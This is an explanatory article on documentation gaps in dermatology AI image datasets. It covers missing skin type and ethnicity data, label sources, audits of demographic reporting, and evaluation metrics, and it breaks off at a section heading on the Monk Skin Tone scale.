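# Dataset documentation in dermatology AI: missing patient demographics, inconsistent disease labels and reproducibility

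## What a skin image dataset contains and what its documentation should say

Dermatology AI is software that takes a picture of skin and returns a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses or an estimate of cancer risk. To build most of these systems, developers give a model thousands of images labelled with diagnoses, adjust it until its answers match the labels, and then test it on images they kept aside. What the model can learn and what outsiders can later find out about it both depend on these images.

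A skin image dataset may contain clinical images, which are ordinary photographs of the skin, or dermoscopic images, which are magnified views taken through a dermatoscope, a lens with its own lighting. Each image normally comes with a reference label, the diagnosis that developers treat as correct, and with metadata such as the patient's age and sex, the body site, and perhaps the skin tone or the camera. The written documentation that accompanies the files should describe where the images came from, whom they show, who labelled them and how, what the collectors removed or altered, and what uses the licence permits. Datasheets are designed to record this information as structured sets of questions and answers.

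*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,135,082 distinct images from 29 public datasets. The vast majority of the images were missing at least one piece of basic patient data, such as skin tone, age or gender.

### Datasets, atlases and access

Developers also train models on dermatology atlases, which began as teaching material. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) defined a dataset as images supplied in one or a few compressed files, and an atlas as a mainly educational resource that has "atlas" in its title or spreads its pictures over many web pages. Students can learn what a disease looks like from a picture without knowing the patient's age, and atlases record little about patients. Wen and colleagues imported 1,407 skin cancer images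 from four atlases. Body site was recorded for 54.4% of them, and age, sex, ethnicity and skin type for none.

Datasets and atlases overlap, because some datasets are repackaged atlases. For example, the SD-260 dataset contains some images from DermQuest, an atlas that has gone offline, so users can no longer look up the original pages for those images.

Access to skin image datasets also varies. Wen and colleagues called a dataset open if anyone can download it, even if they must first register or send an email, and regulated if users must pay, sign a formal institutional agreement or obtain ethical approval. They found 21 open datasets and eight regulated ones. Many more images never leave the hospital or company that holds them. *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets* (Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 70 studies and estimated that about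 three quarters of their images were private. Outsiders have only the paper's description of those images to rely on.

### The collections that recur

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities and industry founded in 2013, runs the archive that studies in this field use most. *From Principles to Practice*, an account of the archive by Kurtansky, one of its administrators, reported 549,575 images in 53 public datasets and about 650,000 more under embargo. ISIC also runs challenges in which teams train models on one set of images and submit predictions for another. According to ISIC, the 2024 challenge drew 3,400 participants.

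HAM10000 ("Human Against Machine with 10000 training images") is part of that archive. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018, *The HAM10000 dataset*) collected its 10,015 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, and sorted them into seven diagnostic classes.

Fitzpatrick17k holds 16,577 clinical images of 114 skin conditions. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) took the images from two online atlases for *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. Annotators later added skin types by looking at the images, and it is not known whether biopsies confirmed the diagnoses. The dataset is still in use. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) started with the 11,394 images that remained after removing duplicates.

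Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) is much smaller, at 656 clinical images, but every lesion in it has a biopsy result. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built it from Stanford clinic records to compare models' performance on light and dark skin (*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, 2022).

SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, contains images contributed by the public rather than collected in clinics. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) recruited American internet users who were searching for skin complaints, and released 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions, mostly rashes, allergic reactions and infections. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used SCIN to test general-purpose AI models.

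### From clinic to benchmark

One training image from the 2016 ISIC challenge shows a melanoma on the back of a man aged about 55. ISIC's public record of the case has ten fields: age, sex, body site, image type, whether a biopsy took place at the time, whether the lesion consists of pigment cells, the diagnosis at three levels of detail, and the method of confirmation, which was histopathology. The record doesn't include skin type, ethnicity or camera, all of which clinic staff could have written down. The history of this lesion is not public, but other teams' descriptions of their own procedures show where such details tend to be lost.

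A skin image dataset begins with patients' visits to a clinician. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (Górecki, Tatka and Brusey, 2025) describes how the clinician inspects a lesion by eye and then through a dermatoscope, and sends a suspicious one for excision and histopathology, the examination of the tissue under a microscope. Almost all the relevant information can be collected at this stage. The patient can say how long the lesion has been there, whether a parent had melanoma, how easily their skin burns and how they describe their own race. Much of this ends up in free-text notes or is not recorded at all.

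At Stanford, staff photograph every biopsied lesion from about six inches away, usually with a clinic smartphone. Vienna used film slides before it had digital cameras, and several digital systems after that. Device, lighting and distance all affect the image, yet only 12 of the 21 open datasets that Wen and colleagues reviewed named the device. According to ISIC, part of the reason is that off-the-shelf cameras are good enough for most skin photography, so dermatology developed without its own version of DICOM. Other specialties use that standard to keep an image together with data on the patient and the machine.

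Each image must then be matched to its diagnosis. The Queensland practice kept its images in monthly PowerPoint files, one to a slide, each with a lesion number that linked it to a separate Excel database. Tschandl and colleagues extracted 36,802 images with a matching pathology report and kept 2,259. They dropped lesions without pigment, overview shots, and cases whose diagnosis was missing or did not fit the seven classes. Users can't see these exclusions in the finished files, so they must rely on the documentation to learn which patients were left out. The team also manually corrected the colours of images that were too dark or had a yellow or green cast. This helps human viewers, but anyone who later estimates skin colour from those images is measuring the corrected colours. Only four of Wen's 21 datasets reported whether a reviewer had processed or adjusted the images.

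Collectors remove identifying details before they release a dataset. For HAM10000, they excluded images that showed clothing, jewellery or tattoos and cleared the EXIF data, where a camera stores the date, its settings and its model name. Ward and colleagues blacked out faces, tattoos and text in SCIN and gave ages in ten-year bands. Where fewer than ten people shared a combination of potentially identifying traits, they changed the values to "unknown" or merged them into a larger group. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it hides details about people with the rarest combinations of traits, and fairness tests already have too few of these people.

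Information is also lost when images are uploaded. The field list in ISIC (2024) requires contributors to supply a licence, a name to credit and a filename. Age, sex, skin type, diagnosis and the method of confirming the diagnosis are optional, and the list has no field for race or ethnicity. Contributors sometimes have information that the archive cannot hold. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* had to put its additional information on skin type in a supplement. In other cases, collectors do not share information they have. The DDI team used each patient's age and sex to match patients, but the evaluators in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* had only images, diagnoses and skin types, so they could not test Aysa, a popular app that requires age and symptoms.

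Researchers then split the images into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, which developers use to choose settings, and a test set, which they use to measure final performance. All pictures of one lesion, and preferably of one patient, need to be in the same set. HAM10000 contains several shots of some lesions at different magnifications, so a random split by image can put one shot in the training set and a near-duplicate in the test set. This overlap is a form of data leakage, and it makes a model look better than it is. Researchers can use lesion and patient identifiers to prevent it only where those identifiers exist and are consistent. ISIC warns that the same patient may appear under different identifiers in separately contributed batches.

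Organisers of a benchmark, a test set that many teams share, often withhold the test diagnoses so that teams cannot tune their models to them. For its 2020 challenge, ISIC (2020) published diagnoses for the 33,126 training images, but only a patient identifier, sex, age and body site for the 10,982 test images. An outsider therefore cannot work out how many melanomas a model missed in women, even though the patients' sex is published.

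### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

The counts below come from *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device*, in which dermatologists made 1,800 management decisions from clinical images alone. The same calculations apply to a model.

| | Malignant lesion | Benign lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Judged suspicious | 630 (true positives) | 316 (false positives) |
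| Judged harmless | 270 (false negatives) | 584 (true negatives) |
| Total | 900 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the reader flags, here 630 of 900, or 70.0%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that the reader does not flag, here 584 of 900, or 64.9%.

A model usually gives a score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold above which a lesion counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4 and two moles score 0.6 and 0.1. The melanoma scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect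 ranking gives 1.

A model can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless at the threshold used to classify images. Of the three models that Daneshjou and colleagues tested on DDI, the one trained on HAM10000 had the highest AUROC, 0.67, but it classified most lesions as benign because the threshold that worked on its original test data did not work on DDI.

An overall figure can also hide poor performance on one group. DeepDerm, another of the three, detected 34 of 49 cancers on the lightest skin types (a sensitivity of 0.69) but 11 of 48 on the darkest (0.23). *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a later meta-analysis of 18 studies, still found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. Calculating performance for each group requires knowing which group each image belongs to.

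### Race, ethnicity, ancestry, skin colour and reaction to sunlight

Images can be grouped by patients' race, ethnicity, ancestry, skin colour or reaction to sunlight, depending on which of these the collectors recorded. Race is a social category that patients usually choose from a list. Ethnicity refers to a shared culture, language or origin. Ancestry refers to the populations a person is descended from. Skin colour is a physical property that an instrument can measure. The six-step Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) describes how readily skin burns or tans in sunlight, although dermatologists often use it as a stand-in for skin colour.

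The DDI team had to distinguish race from skin type to build its dataset. It searched Stanford's records for biopsied patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, then assigned each a skin type from clinic notes and photographs. The search was meant to find patients with dark skin (types V and VI), but it also found patients with types III and IV. For the comparison group, the team looked for patients with types I and II, regardless of race.

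SCIN has separate fields for race or ethnicity, the contributor's report of skin type, a dermatologist's estimate of skin type from the image, and a rating on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale. Contributors and dermatologists disagreed about skin type for many images. Skin tone ratings of the same images also differed between annotators in the United States and India.

Skin colour and race can't substitute for each other because they relate to different causes of error. Skin colour affects the image itself. Redness, for example, is harder to capture in photographs of dark skin. Race is tied to things that photographs don't show, such as access to care. Górecki and colleagues report five-year melanoma survival in the United States as 94% among White patients and 70% among Black patients, and note that people with darker skin often present at later stages. If a dataset records only skin colour,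 a tester can check whether a model struggles with images of dark skin, but not whether it fails Black patients for some other reason. If it records only race, the tester can't reliably infer skin colour, since people who describe themselves as Hispanic, for example, range from very light to very dark.

Nationality is an even poorer substitute, yet even careful reviews use it. Wen and colleagues report "Brazilian" as an ethnicity. The 2021 review by Daneshjou and colleagues gives an ethnicity breakdown for HAM10000 that consists of nationalities, including 22.6% Australian and 2.0% Portuguese. It mistakenly includes the Portuguese share, which belongs to PH2, a separate dataset that Tschandl and colleagues listed for comparison with HAM10000. The Austrian and Australian images alone add up to HAM10000's total of 10,015.

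### Absent, unrecorded and unreported groups

When a paper gives no result for patients with dark skin, there are three possible reasons, and readers often run them together.

A dataset may contain no images of a patient group. Only seven of the 70 studies in the 2021 review gave any information on skin type, and four of those seven reported having no images of types V and VI. A group can also be missing for only some conditions. Fitzpatrick17k includes type VI skin but has no type VI images for 25 of its 114 conditions. Filling these gaps requires collecting images of more patients.

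A dataset may also include a group of patients without recording who belongs to it. The two atlases used to build Fitzpatrick17k had no skin type labels until Groh and colleagues' annotators added them, labelling 2,168 images as type V or VI. Gröger and colleagues used software to estimate skin type, which raised the share of images with a skin type by 97.1 percentage points. Their finding that types V and VI make up 5.8% of public images is therefore based almost entirely on estimates. The clinic's records are a better source where they survive, because annotators and software can only judge what a picture shows, not how patients describe their race or whether they burn in the sun.

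Finally, the dataset may record the group but the paper may not report it. Daneshjou and colleagues found studies that used public datasets with published demographic information and left it out. They also describe a study that merged types IV to VI into one category, so readers cannot tell how many patients had type V or VI skin. This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, since the authors already have the data. Readers can sometimes find the missing information themselves, but only if the paper identifies the images it used. Some of the 70 studies used an unspecified subset of a public dataset, so readers cannot tell which patients to look up.

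## How often studies and datasets report who the patients were

Two audits published in November 2021 measured how often patient details were missing. Daneshjou and colleagues checked what research papers reported about their patients, while Wen and colleagues counted which fields in public image datasets were filled in.

### Patient information in research papers

Daneshjou and colleagues searched PubMed for English-language articles from January 2015 to November 2020 that described building or testing a deep learning model on images of skin disease. Of the 70 articles that qualified, 57 presented a new model and 13 tested an existing one. Two investigators independently read each article and its supplement and resolved differences by discussion, and a third checked the extracted data.

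The team was generous in giving credit for race, ethnicity or skin type if the authors described it for at least one of their datasets. But it was strict in requiring the description to appear in the article or its supplement, so authors who used a public dataset without repeating its published demographics got no credit.

Under these rules, 14 of the 70 studies (20.0%) reported race or ethnicity, and seven (10.0%) reported skin type. The team gave no counts for age or sex.

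Even the seven studies that reported skin type offer little information about dark skin. Four had no images of types V and VI, and a fifth merged those types with type IV. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2020) used training data with 3.2% type V and 0.3% type VI images, and its test data had only one type VI image. The seventh study, by Phillips and others, used a test set with 2.0% type V and 0.8% type VI images. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.6% of the US population has type V skin and 9% has type VI. They warn that these figures may be too low, because the study behind them included too few people from racial and ethnic minorities.

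The 70 studies are also not fully independent of one another. Twenty-eight used images from the ISIC archive. Among studies that developed a new model, the median number of images was 10,015, exactly the size of HAM10000. Eight public datasets each appeared in three or more studies, and none came with a breakdown by skin type. When a popular dataset lacks a field, many papers lack it too. Some hospital groups also published several studies without explaining how much their private datasets overlapped.

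The audit covers only articles indexed in PubMed. Much AI research appears as preprints and conference papers, many of which PubMed doesn't index, so the 20% and 10% figures describe the medical literature better than they describe the whole field.

### Patient information in public datasets

Wen and colleagues searched MEDLINE, Google and Google Dataset Search for public image datasets that included melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. They took 106,950 images from 21 open datasets and counted how many had a value in each metadata field.

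Of the images, 76.4% (81,662) came with the patient's age, 77.5% (82,848) with sex and 74.4% (79,561) with body site. Only 2.1% (2,236) came with skin type and 1.3% (1,415) with ethnicity.

Two small datasets have only group-level descriptions of their patients. The 170 images in MED-NODE, from the Netherlands, all show White patients, and the 200 images in PH2, from Portugal, all show skin of type II or III. Adding PH2 brings the number of images with a known skin type to 2,436. Ten of these show type V skin and one shows type VI, less than half a percent in total. The type VI image is probably in PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian set of smartphone photographs in which *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2024) found exactly one. Adding MED-NODE brings the number of images with a known ethnicity to 1,585, none of which shows a patient of African, Afro-Caribbean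 or South Asian background.

The other 104,514 images may well include more type V or VI skin, but they have no skin type labels that researchers could use to find it.

Wen and colleagues also checked what information each of the 21 datasets provided about how it was built. Fourteen listed a country of origin. Of those 14, 11 had images only from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none of the 14 had images from Africa. Twelve datasets included inclusion or exclusion criteria. Users of the other nine can't tell whether the collectors left out, for example, lesions that were on the face or hard to diagnose.

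Only eight datasets gave the number of participants. They contain 48,419 images of 5,130 people, an average of more than nine per person, but the ratio varies widely. PAD-UFES-20 has 2,298 images of 1,373 people, while the test set for the 2020 ISIC challenge has 10,982 images of 690 people. A dataset of 1,000 images with no participant count could therefore show hundreds of patients or a few dozen. Wen's percentages are shares of images, so they can't be read as shares of patients, and the ten type V images may show fewer than ten people.

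Eight datasets listed the period in which the images were collected. Without dates, readers can't easily tell whether two collections from one hospital include the same patients.

Ten datasets reported ethical approval and seven reported participants' consent. For the 14 that did not report consent, Wen and colleagues could not determine whether the collectors had obtained it, received a waiver or never asked. They note that collectors may not need individual consent for old, anonymized images, so a missing consent statement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke a rule.

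### Why the percentages differ

The two audits put skin type reporting at 10% in papers and 2% in datasets, but these figures don't show that datasets are five times worse. The percentages have different denominators, and one measures what authors wrote while the other measures what collectors released.

Suppose the literature consists of ten papers. Nine use the same public dataset of 10,000 images, which records every patient's age but no skin types, and their authors don't mention age. The tenth uses 500 private images and includes a table of skin types but no ages. An audit of papers by Daneshjou's rules would correctly find that 10% reported skin type and 0% reported age. An audit of public images by Wen's method would also be correct in finding that skin type was recorded for 0% of images and age for 100%.

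The audits also differ in scope. Daneshjou and colleagues included studies of any skin disease, and about three quarters of the images in those studies were private. Wen and colleagues examined only open datasets that included skin cancers. A hospital that records skin type but never releases its images can raise the percentage of papers that report skin type, but not the percentage of public images that have it recorded.

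Alipour and colleagues used a third unit, the dataset, so a collection of 200 images counts as much as one of 30,000. They listed 54 datasets used in 132 papers and recorded whether each provided sex, age, ethnicity and skin type. Age was available in 35.2% of datasets, less than half of Wen's figure for images, partly because the large ISIC collections usually record age and many small datasets don't. Skin type was available in three of the 54 (5.6%): PAD-UFES-20, Fitzpatrick17k and DDI.

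The list of datasets contains errors, so these percentages are approximate. The training set for the 2020 ISIC challenge appears twice under different names, once with ethnicity marked as available and once without. ISIC did not publish ethnicity data for this set. The Edinburgh Dermofit library, with 1,300 images, also seems to appear twice, and the two entries differ on age and sex. The list therefore covers fewer than 54 separate datasets.

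Percentages of images have a different weakness because one large release can shift them. Fitzpatrick17k, which is not among Wen's 21 datasets, has 16,577 images, of which 16,012 have a skin type. Adding it would have raised the share of Wen's images with a skin type from 2.1% to 14.8%, without a change in how the other collectors worked.

### Change since 2021

Ragi, Desai and colleagues (2025) published a newer review in the dermatology journal *Cutis* in November 2025, but they ran their PubMed search on September 18, 2022, so it doesn't cover the most recent papers. From 1,016 search results, they selected 58 articles on machine learning for diagnosis or screening. These included articles on wounds, psoriasis, acne and fungal nail infections as well as pigmented lesions.

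In the review by Ragi and colleagues, 14 of the 58 articles (24%) provided information about Fitzpatrick skin type, and six (10.3%) included any information about skin tone in the dataset. The review defines neither category. Its methods section mentions recording details about skin type in the articles or in the datasets, so the 14 may be articles that discuss skin type anywhere, and the six may be those that describe the images used. If so, the 10.3% should be compared with the 10.0% from 2021, which would suggest that reporting had not changed. Using the 24% instead would suggest that it had more than doubled.

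The figures for race are also close, at 12 of 58 articles (20.7%) compared with 14 of 70 (20.0%) in the 2021 review. This is weak evidence that reporting stayed flat, because some articles are probably in both reviews. Both teams searched PubMed, and Ragi's stated criteria don't exclude the years that Daneshjou and colleagues covered. Ragi and colleagues don't list their 58 articles, so outsiders can't measure the overlap.

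There are other reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Ragi and colleagues present the 20.7% as a share of articles on deep learning models, but they divide by all 58 articles, of which, by their own count, only 42 used convolutional or other deep networks. Twelve and six are also the whole numbers closest to 20% and 10% of 58, and the sentence that reports them is worded much like the one in the 2021 abstract. Readers have no way to check whether this is a coincidence.

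Ragi and colleagues also found that 34 of the 58 articles (58.7%) included images of "skin of color", but this is not a count of articles with type V or VI skin. The review describes Chinese investigators as using only images of darker skin, and China was the most common country of origin, with 17 articles.

These counts depend heavily on definitions, as an earlier one shows. Ragi and colleagues report that Kim, Kobic and Vidal's *Distribution of race and Fitzpatrick skin types in data sets* (2021) found that nine of 52 deep learning articles (17.3%) reported race, skin type or both, and that four (7.7%) reported both. The 17.3% is lower than Daneshjou's figure for race or ethnicity alone, although both teams published in the same year.

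Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) conducted an umbrella review (a review of reviews) titled *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* They searched three databases in November 2024 and found 37 systematic reviews of AI for skin cancer, published between 2008 and 2024. Nineteen did not address skin tone or ethnicity, and seven mentioned only that datasets should be more diverse. Four examined the reporting of Fitzpatrick skin type, six used country of origin as a stand-in, and one looked at both ethnicity and country.

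Sollis and colleagues conclude that reviewers' attention to patient demographics has improved only moderately. They report that five of six reviews from before 2020 (83.3%) omitted demographic information, and that 21 of 31 later ones (67.7%) either omitted it or only called for more diversity. Because those percentages use different definitions, a like-for-like comparison has to come from their underlying counts. The share of reviews that ignored skin tone and ethnicity fell from five of six to 14 of 31 (45%), and the share that examined some data on them rose from one of six to ten of 31 (32%). That fall is larger than the published comparison suggests, although six reviews are a very small baseline. These figures also reflect what reviewers looked for, and the underlying studies may have reported no more than before.

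The umbrella review classifies *Determining the clinical applicability of machine learning models through assessment of reporting* (Steele and colleagues, 2023) as examining only country of origin, although one of that paper's main aims was to assess results by skin type. The umbrella review's count of datasets should also be treated with caution. Sollis and colleagues identified 35 datasets and found skin tone annotations in three: PAD-UFES-20, DermNet NZ and a set from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Alipour and colleagues also found three, but only PAD-UFES-20 is on both lists. Fitzpatrick17k and DDI are missing from the umbrella review's list.

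Its abstract also states that more than 70% of datasets came from light-skinned populations. The underlying figure is the share of dataset contributors based in North America, Europe or Oceania, regions that Sollis and colleagues classified as predominantly light-skinned. By that rule, DDI would count as light-skinned, even though a team in California built it specifically to include dark skin.

#### Results for each skin type

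Authors report results for separate skin types even less often than they describe their patients. Steele and colleagues examined 114 studies of skin cancer models published between January 2012 and September 2021 and found only one that reported performance across all six skin types. Its test set had 3,756 images, of which nine showed type I skin and one showed type VI. The study appears to be *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, the one with a single type VI test image in Daneshjou's audit. The result for type VI is close to meaningless because it is based on one image.

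Low numbers are a fair reason for leaving out a result, but they don't explain every omission. Sollis and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Liu and others that found 22 studies in which at least 10% of the training data showed skin of colour. None of the 22 gave results by Fitzpatrick type. These studies may still have had too few dark-skinned patients in their test data, but the researchers had access to images of such patients. In their 2024 review of 232 studies, Jairath and others also found few with separate results, even though concerns about skin tone were well known by then.

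#### Recent evidence

Many more public images have skin type labels than in 2021, but their share of the total is almost the same. Gröger and colleagues' figures imply that collectors had recorded a skin type for at most 2.9% of 1.1 million public images by January 2026, or about 33,000. Wen and colleagues found 2,236 in 2021. The number of labels therefore grew about fifteenfold, while the number of images grew about tenfold. Most of the added images came from large collections without recorded skin types.

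In *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the dermoscopy literature up to the end of September 2026. They still found that studies measured skin tone inconsistently and rarely estimated accuracy for separate skin types. They see the same pattern in AI research and cite PROVE-AI, a study in which 96% of participants were White. Their review is narrative, so it includes no percentage to compare with the earlier ones.

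None of the audits in the table counts papers published after September 2022, except through other reviews. They show that reporting was poor up to that point and that reviewers have since paid more attention to it, but they can't show whether authors now describe their patients better.

| Audit | Year | What it covers | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshjou and colleagues | 2021 | Articles from 2015 to 2020 | 70 papers | Race or ethnicity in 14 (20.0%); skin type in 7 (10.0%) |
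| Kim and colleagues | 2021 | Deep learning articles | 52 papers | Race, skin type or both in 9 (17.3%); both in 4 (7.7%) |
| Wen and colleagues | 2021 | 21 open skin cancer datasets | 106,950 images | Age 76.4%; sex 77.5%; ethnicity 1.3%; skin type 2.1% |
| Steele and colleagues | 2023 | Articles from 2012 to 2021 | 114 papers | Results across all skin types in 1 (0.9%) |
| Alipour and colleagues | 2024 | Datasets used in 132 papers | 54 datasets | Age in 35.2%; skin type in 3 (5.6%) |
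| Ragi and colleagues | 2025 | Articles found in September 2022 | 58 papers | Race or ethnicity in 12 (20.7%); skin type in 14 (24%) or 6 (10.3%) |
| Sollis and colleagues | 2026 | Reviews from 2008 to 2024 | 37 reviews | Skin tone and ethnicity ignored in 19 (51.4%) |

### Explanations for the missing fields

Researchers have offered several explanations for the missing patient information. A good one has to account for why age, sex and body site are available for about three quarters of images in Wen's data, but skin type for about one in 50 and ethnicity for about one in 75.

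This imbalance affects which kinds of bias researchers can study. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) examines differences between age groups and between the sexes. The researchers started with 81,155 dermoscopic images from ISIC and had 70,843 left after removing lesions with no recorded age. The same study by skin type on Wen's 21 datasets would have had 2,436 images, 11 of them from the two darkest types.

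Daneshjou and colleagues cite patient privacy as a reason why medical images often stay inside the institutions that collected them. Privacy can explain why a hospital withholds a whole dataset, but it is a less convincing reason to release age and withhold skin type. Age, sex and body site together usually narrow down a patient's identity more than skin type on a six-point scale does. The exception is a patient whose skin type is rare in the dataset, like the one person with type VI skin in PAD-UFES-20. Collectors can protect such patients without deleting the field for everyone else, as SCIN's creators did by masking only rare combinations of traits. Privacy is an even weaker reason to leave out totals, since stating how many patients had each skin type need not identify anyone unless the groups are tiny. MED-NODE's and PH2's creators described their patients in this way.

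Wen and colleagues suggest that collecting metadata takes substantial time, effort and approvals. This would explain fairly well why skin type is reported less often than age and sex. Clinics record age and sex when they register a patient, so a dataset's creators can copy them, but someone has to ask about skin type or judge it. Body site also takes work, because staff must enter it for every lesion, yet it is available almost as often as age. This is probably because clinicians need the body site to find the lesion again and to tell the pathologist where the tissue came from, whereas they can often manage a suspicious mole without recording the patient's skin type.

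The effort and expense of collecting data are a weaker explanation for missing race and ethnicity. Some hospitals, such as Stanford, already ask patients how they describe their race, and copying the answer should take no more effort than copying their age. At other hospitals, dataset creators would have to contact patients again, which would be expensive and sometimes impossible.

Eleven of Wen's 21 datasets consist of images taken during ordinary care, two of images taken for research, and three of pictures reused from atlases. The other five have no stated reason for why the images were taken. A team that assembles a dataset years after the visits depends on what staff wrote down at the time. Those records would include age and sex but lack skin type wherever staff did not routinely note it.

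Still, some missing information can be filled in later. For *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, researchers took age, sex and the clinician's estimate of skin type from the health records of about 2,500 cases. Where the record had no skin type, they judged it from the images. Such estimates are less reliable than information gathered in person, but they let researchers check performance by group. For most photographs, however, the researchers had no record of which smartphone was used, and for photographs taken in the clinic they did not know who had held the camera.

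Randomized trials also often omit participants' skin colour or race, even though researchers decide what to record before enrolling anyone and can ask participants directly instead of relying on old records. *Shades of evidence*, a review of 49 randomized trials related to melanoma, found that 24 (49%) reported skin colour or race. Two of six trials did so before 1999, seven of 12 from 2000 to 2009, 11 of 22 in the 2010s and four of nine since 2020, with no statistically significant difference between periods. Among the trials that reported it, 11 used the Fitzpatrick scale or a tendency to sunburn, five used race or ethnicity, and eight used scales of their own. The trials reported this information more often than the AI papers did, but the comparison is loose because they are a different kind of research.

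Both 2021 audits mention the lack of dermatology-specific guidance on what to report. That can't be the whole explanation for the missing information, because collectors recorded age and sex without such guidance. Those details were already in the clinic's records. An agreed list of fields would make more difference for information that nobody gathers by default.

*Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, which documents a set of eye images, cites MINIMAR, a reporting standard for medical AI under which developers should report at least patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The list of demographic items leaves out skin type, which is understandable for a standard that covers all of medicine but a serious omission for images of skin. Neither of the 2021 audits gives a figure for how often socioeconomic status was reported.

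An agreed list of metadata fields can also perpetuate gaps. ISIC's upload form, for example, makes skin type optional and omits race and ethnicity. Requiring skin type would improve future contributions, provided that contributors could still mark it as unknown instead of guessing, but it would not fix existing datasets. Górecki and colleagues report that datasets released before 2020 remained the main benchmarks in nearly all dermatology AI studies published between 2020 and 2025, so researchers who use them depend on what the collectors chose to record years earlier.

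## How skin tone is measured, judged from photographs and estimated by software

The skin type in a dataset may come from a dermatologist who asked about sunburn, a patient who filled in a form, a rater who looked at a photograph, or software. Datasets often give these values the same column name, although they measure different things and are prone to different errors. Clinics rarely recorded skin type, so raters or software later supplied most of the values now in use.

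### Asking about sunburn

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose the first dose of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis. Hair and eye colour had proved a poor guide, and some patients burned. Fitzpatrick instead asked patients how their skin reacted to the sun without protection. People with type I always burn and never tan, those with type III sometimes burn and tan gradually, and those with type IV rarely burn and tan easily. The first version covered only white skin. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, were added later and depend more on how the skin looks than on how it reacts to sunlight.

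Assessing a patient's skin type in person is closest to the scale's purpose. The clinician can rephrase a question the patient misunderstands and look at skin that sunlight rarely reaches, such as the inside of the upper arm. The answer still depends on the patient's memory and on whether they have ever spent long in strong sun. It is also a rough guide to colour, since two people who look alike can burn differently. The scale has only two types for everything from brown to black. In *Making skin colour research more inclusive*, published by the University of Leeds in October 2026, the colour scientist Kaida Xiao argues that researchers should study the diversity within darker skin tones instead of treating them as one category.

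Patients can also choose their own Fitzpatrick type, as contributors to SCIN did. This is inexpensive and can capture how their skin burns and tans, which a photograph can't show. But nobody checks the answer, and the options may not fit people who never think about sunburn. Questions about appearance or race can't replace the question about sunburn. *Self-reported pigmentary phenotypes and race* (He, McCulloch and colleagues, 2014), a study of an ethnically diverse population, found that self-reported colouring and race help to predict people's Fitzpatrick type but don't fully determine it.

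SCIN's contributors and dermatologists can disagree about a skin type without either making a mistake. A contributor who burns easily but has a deep tan may correctly choose type II, while a dermatologist who sees only the tan may reasonably estimate type IV.

### Judging skin type from a photograph

Raters who work from photographs see a patch of skin under unknown lighting and must match its colour to a scale based on how easily skin sunburns. A close-up may show little except the rash. Inflammation reddens the surrounding skin, and the palms and soles of people with dark skin are much paler than the rest of their body. Cameras also adjust the exposure automatically, which may brighten dark skin or darken light skin.

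Fitzpatrick17k is the largest public set of clinical images with labels of this kind. Groh and colleagues' annotators assigned 7,755 images to types I and II, 6,089 to types III and IV, and 2,168 to types V and VI. The source atlases had no record of how the patients reacted to sunlight, so nobody can check these labels against the patients' actual skin types.

*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations by Experts, Crowds, and an Algorithm* (2022), by the same group, examined whether it matters who rates skin tone. Groh, Harris and colleagues took 460 images of skin conditions from textbooks and online atlases. Three board-certified dermatologists and two groups of crowd workers, recruited in different ways, estimated the Fitzpatrick type in each image. The dermatologists agreed with the crowds about as well as they agreed with one another. An algorithm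 that calculated skin colour from the pixels and converted it to a Fitzpatrick type did clearly worse.

This is good evidence that a project can use trained crowd workers instead of dermatologists without losing much consistency. It doesn't show whether either group was right, because textbook and atlas images come with no in-person measurements to compare with. The choice of statistic also matters, because if one rater called every image exactly one type darker than another did, their ratings would correlate perfectly but never match. A dataset's share of types V and VI would then depend heavily on which rater the collectors hired.

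The most useful datasets therefore publish every rating. SCIN partly does this, listing up to three dermatologists' estimates of Fitzpatrick type for each contribution, next to the contributor's own answer. Unlike a single consensus label, separate labels let researchers limit a test to images on which the dermatologists agree, or run it once with each set of labels to see whether the result changes.

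### The Monk Skin Tone scale

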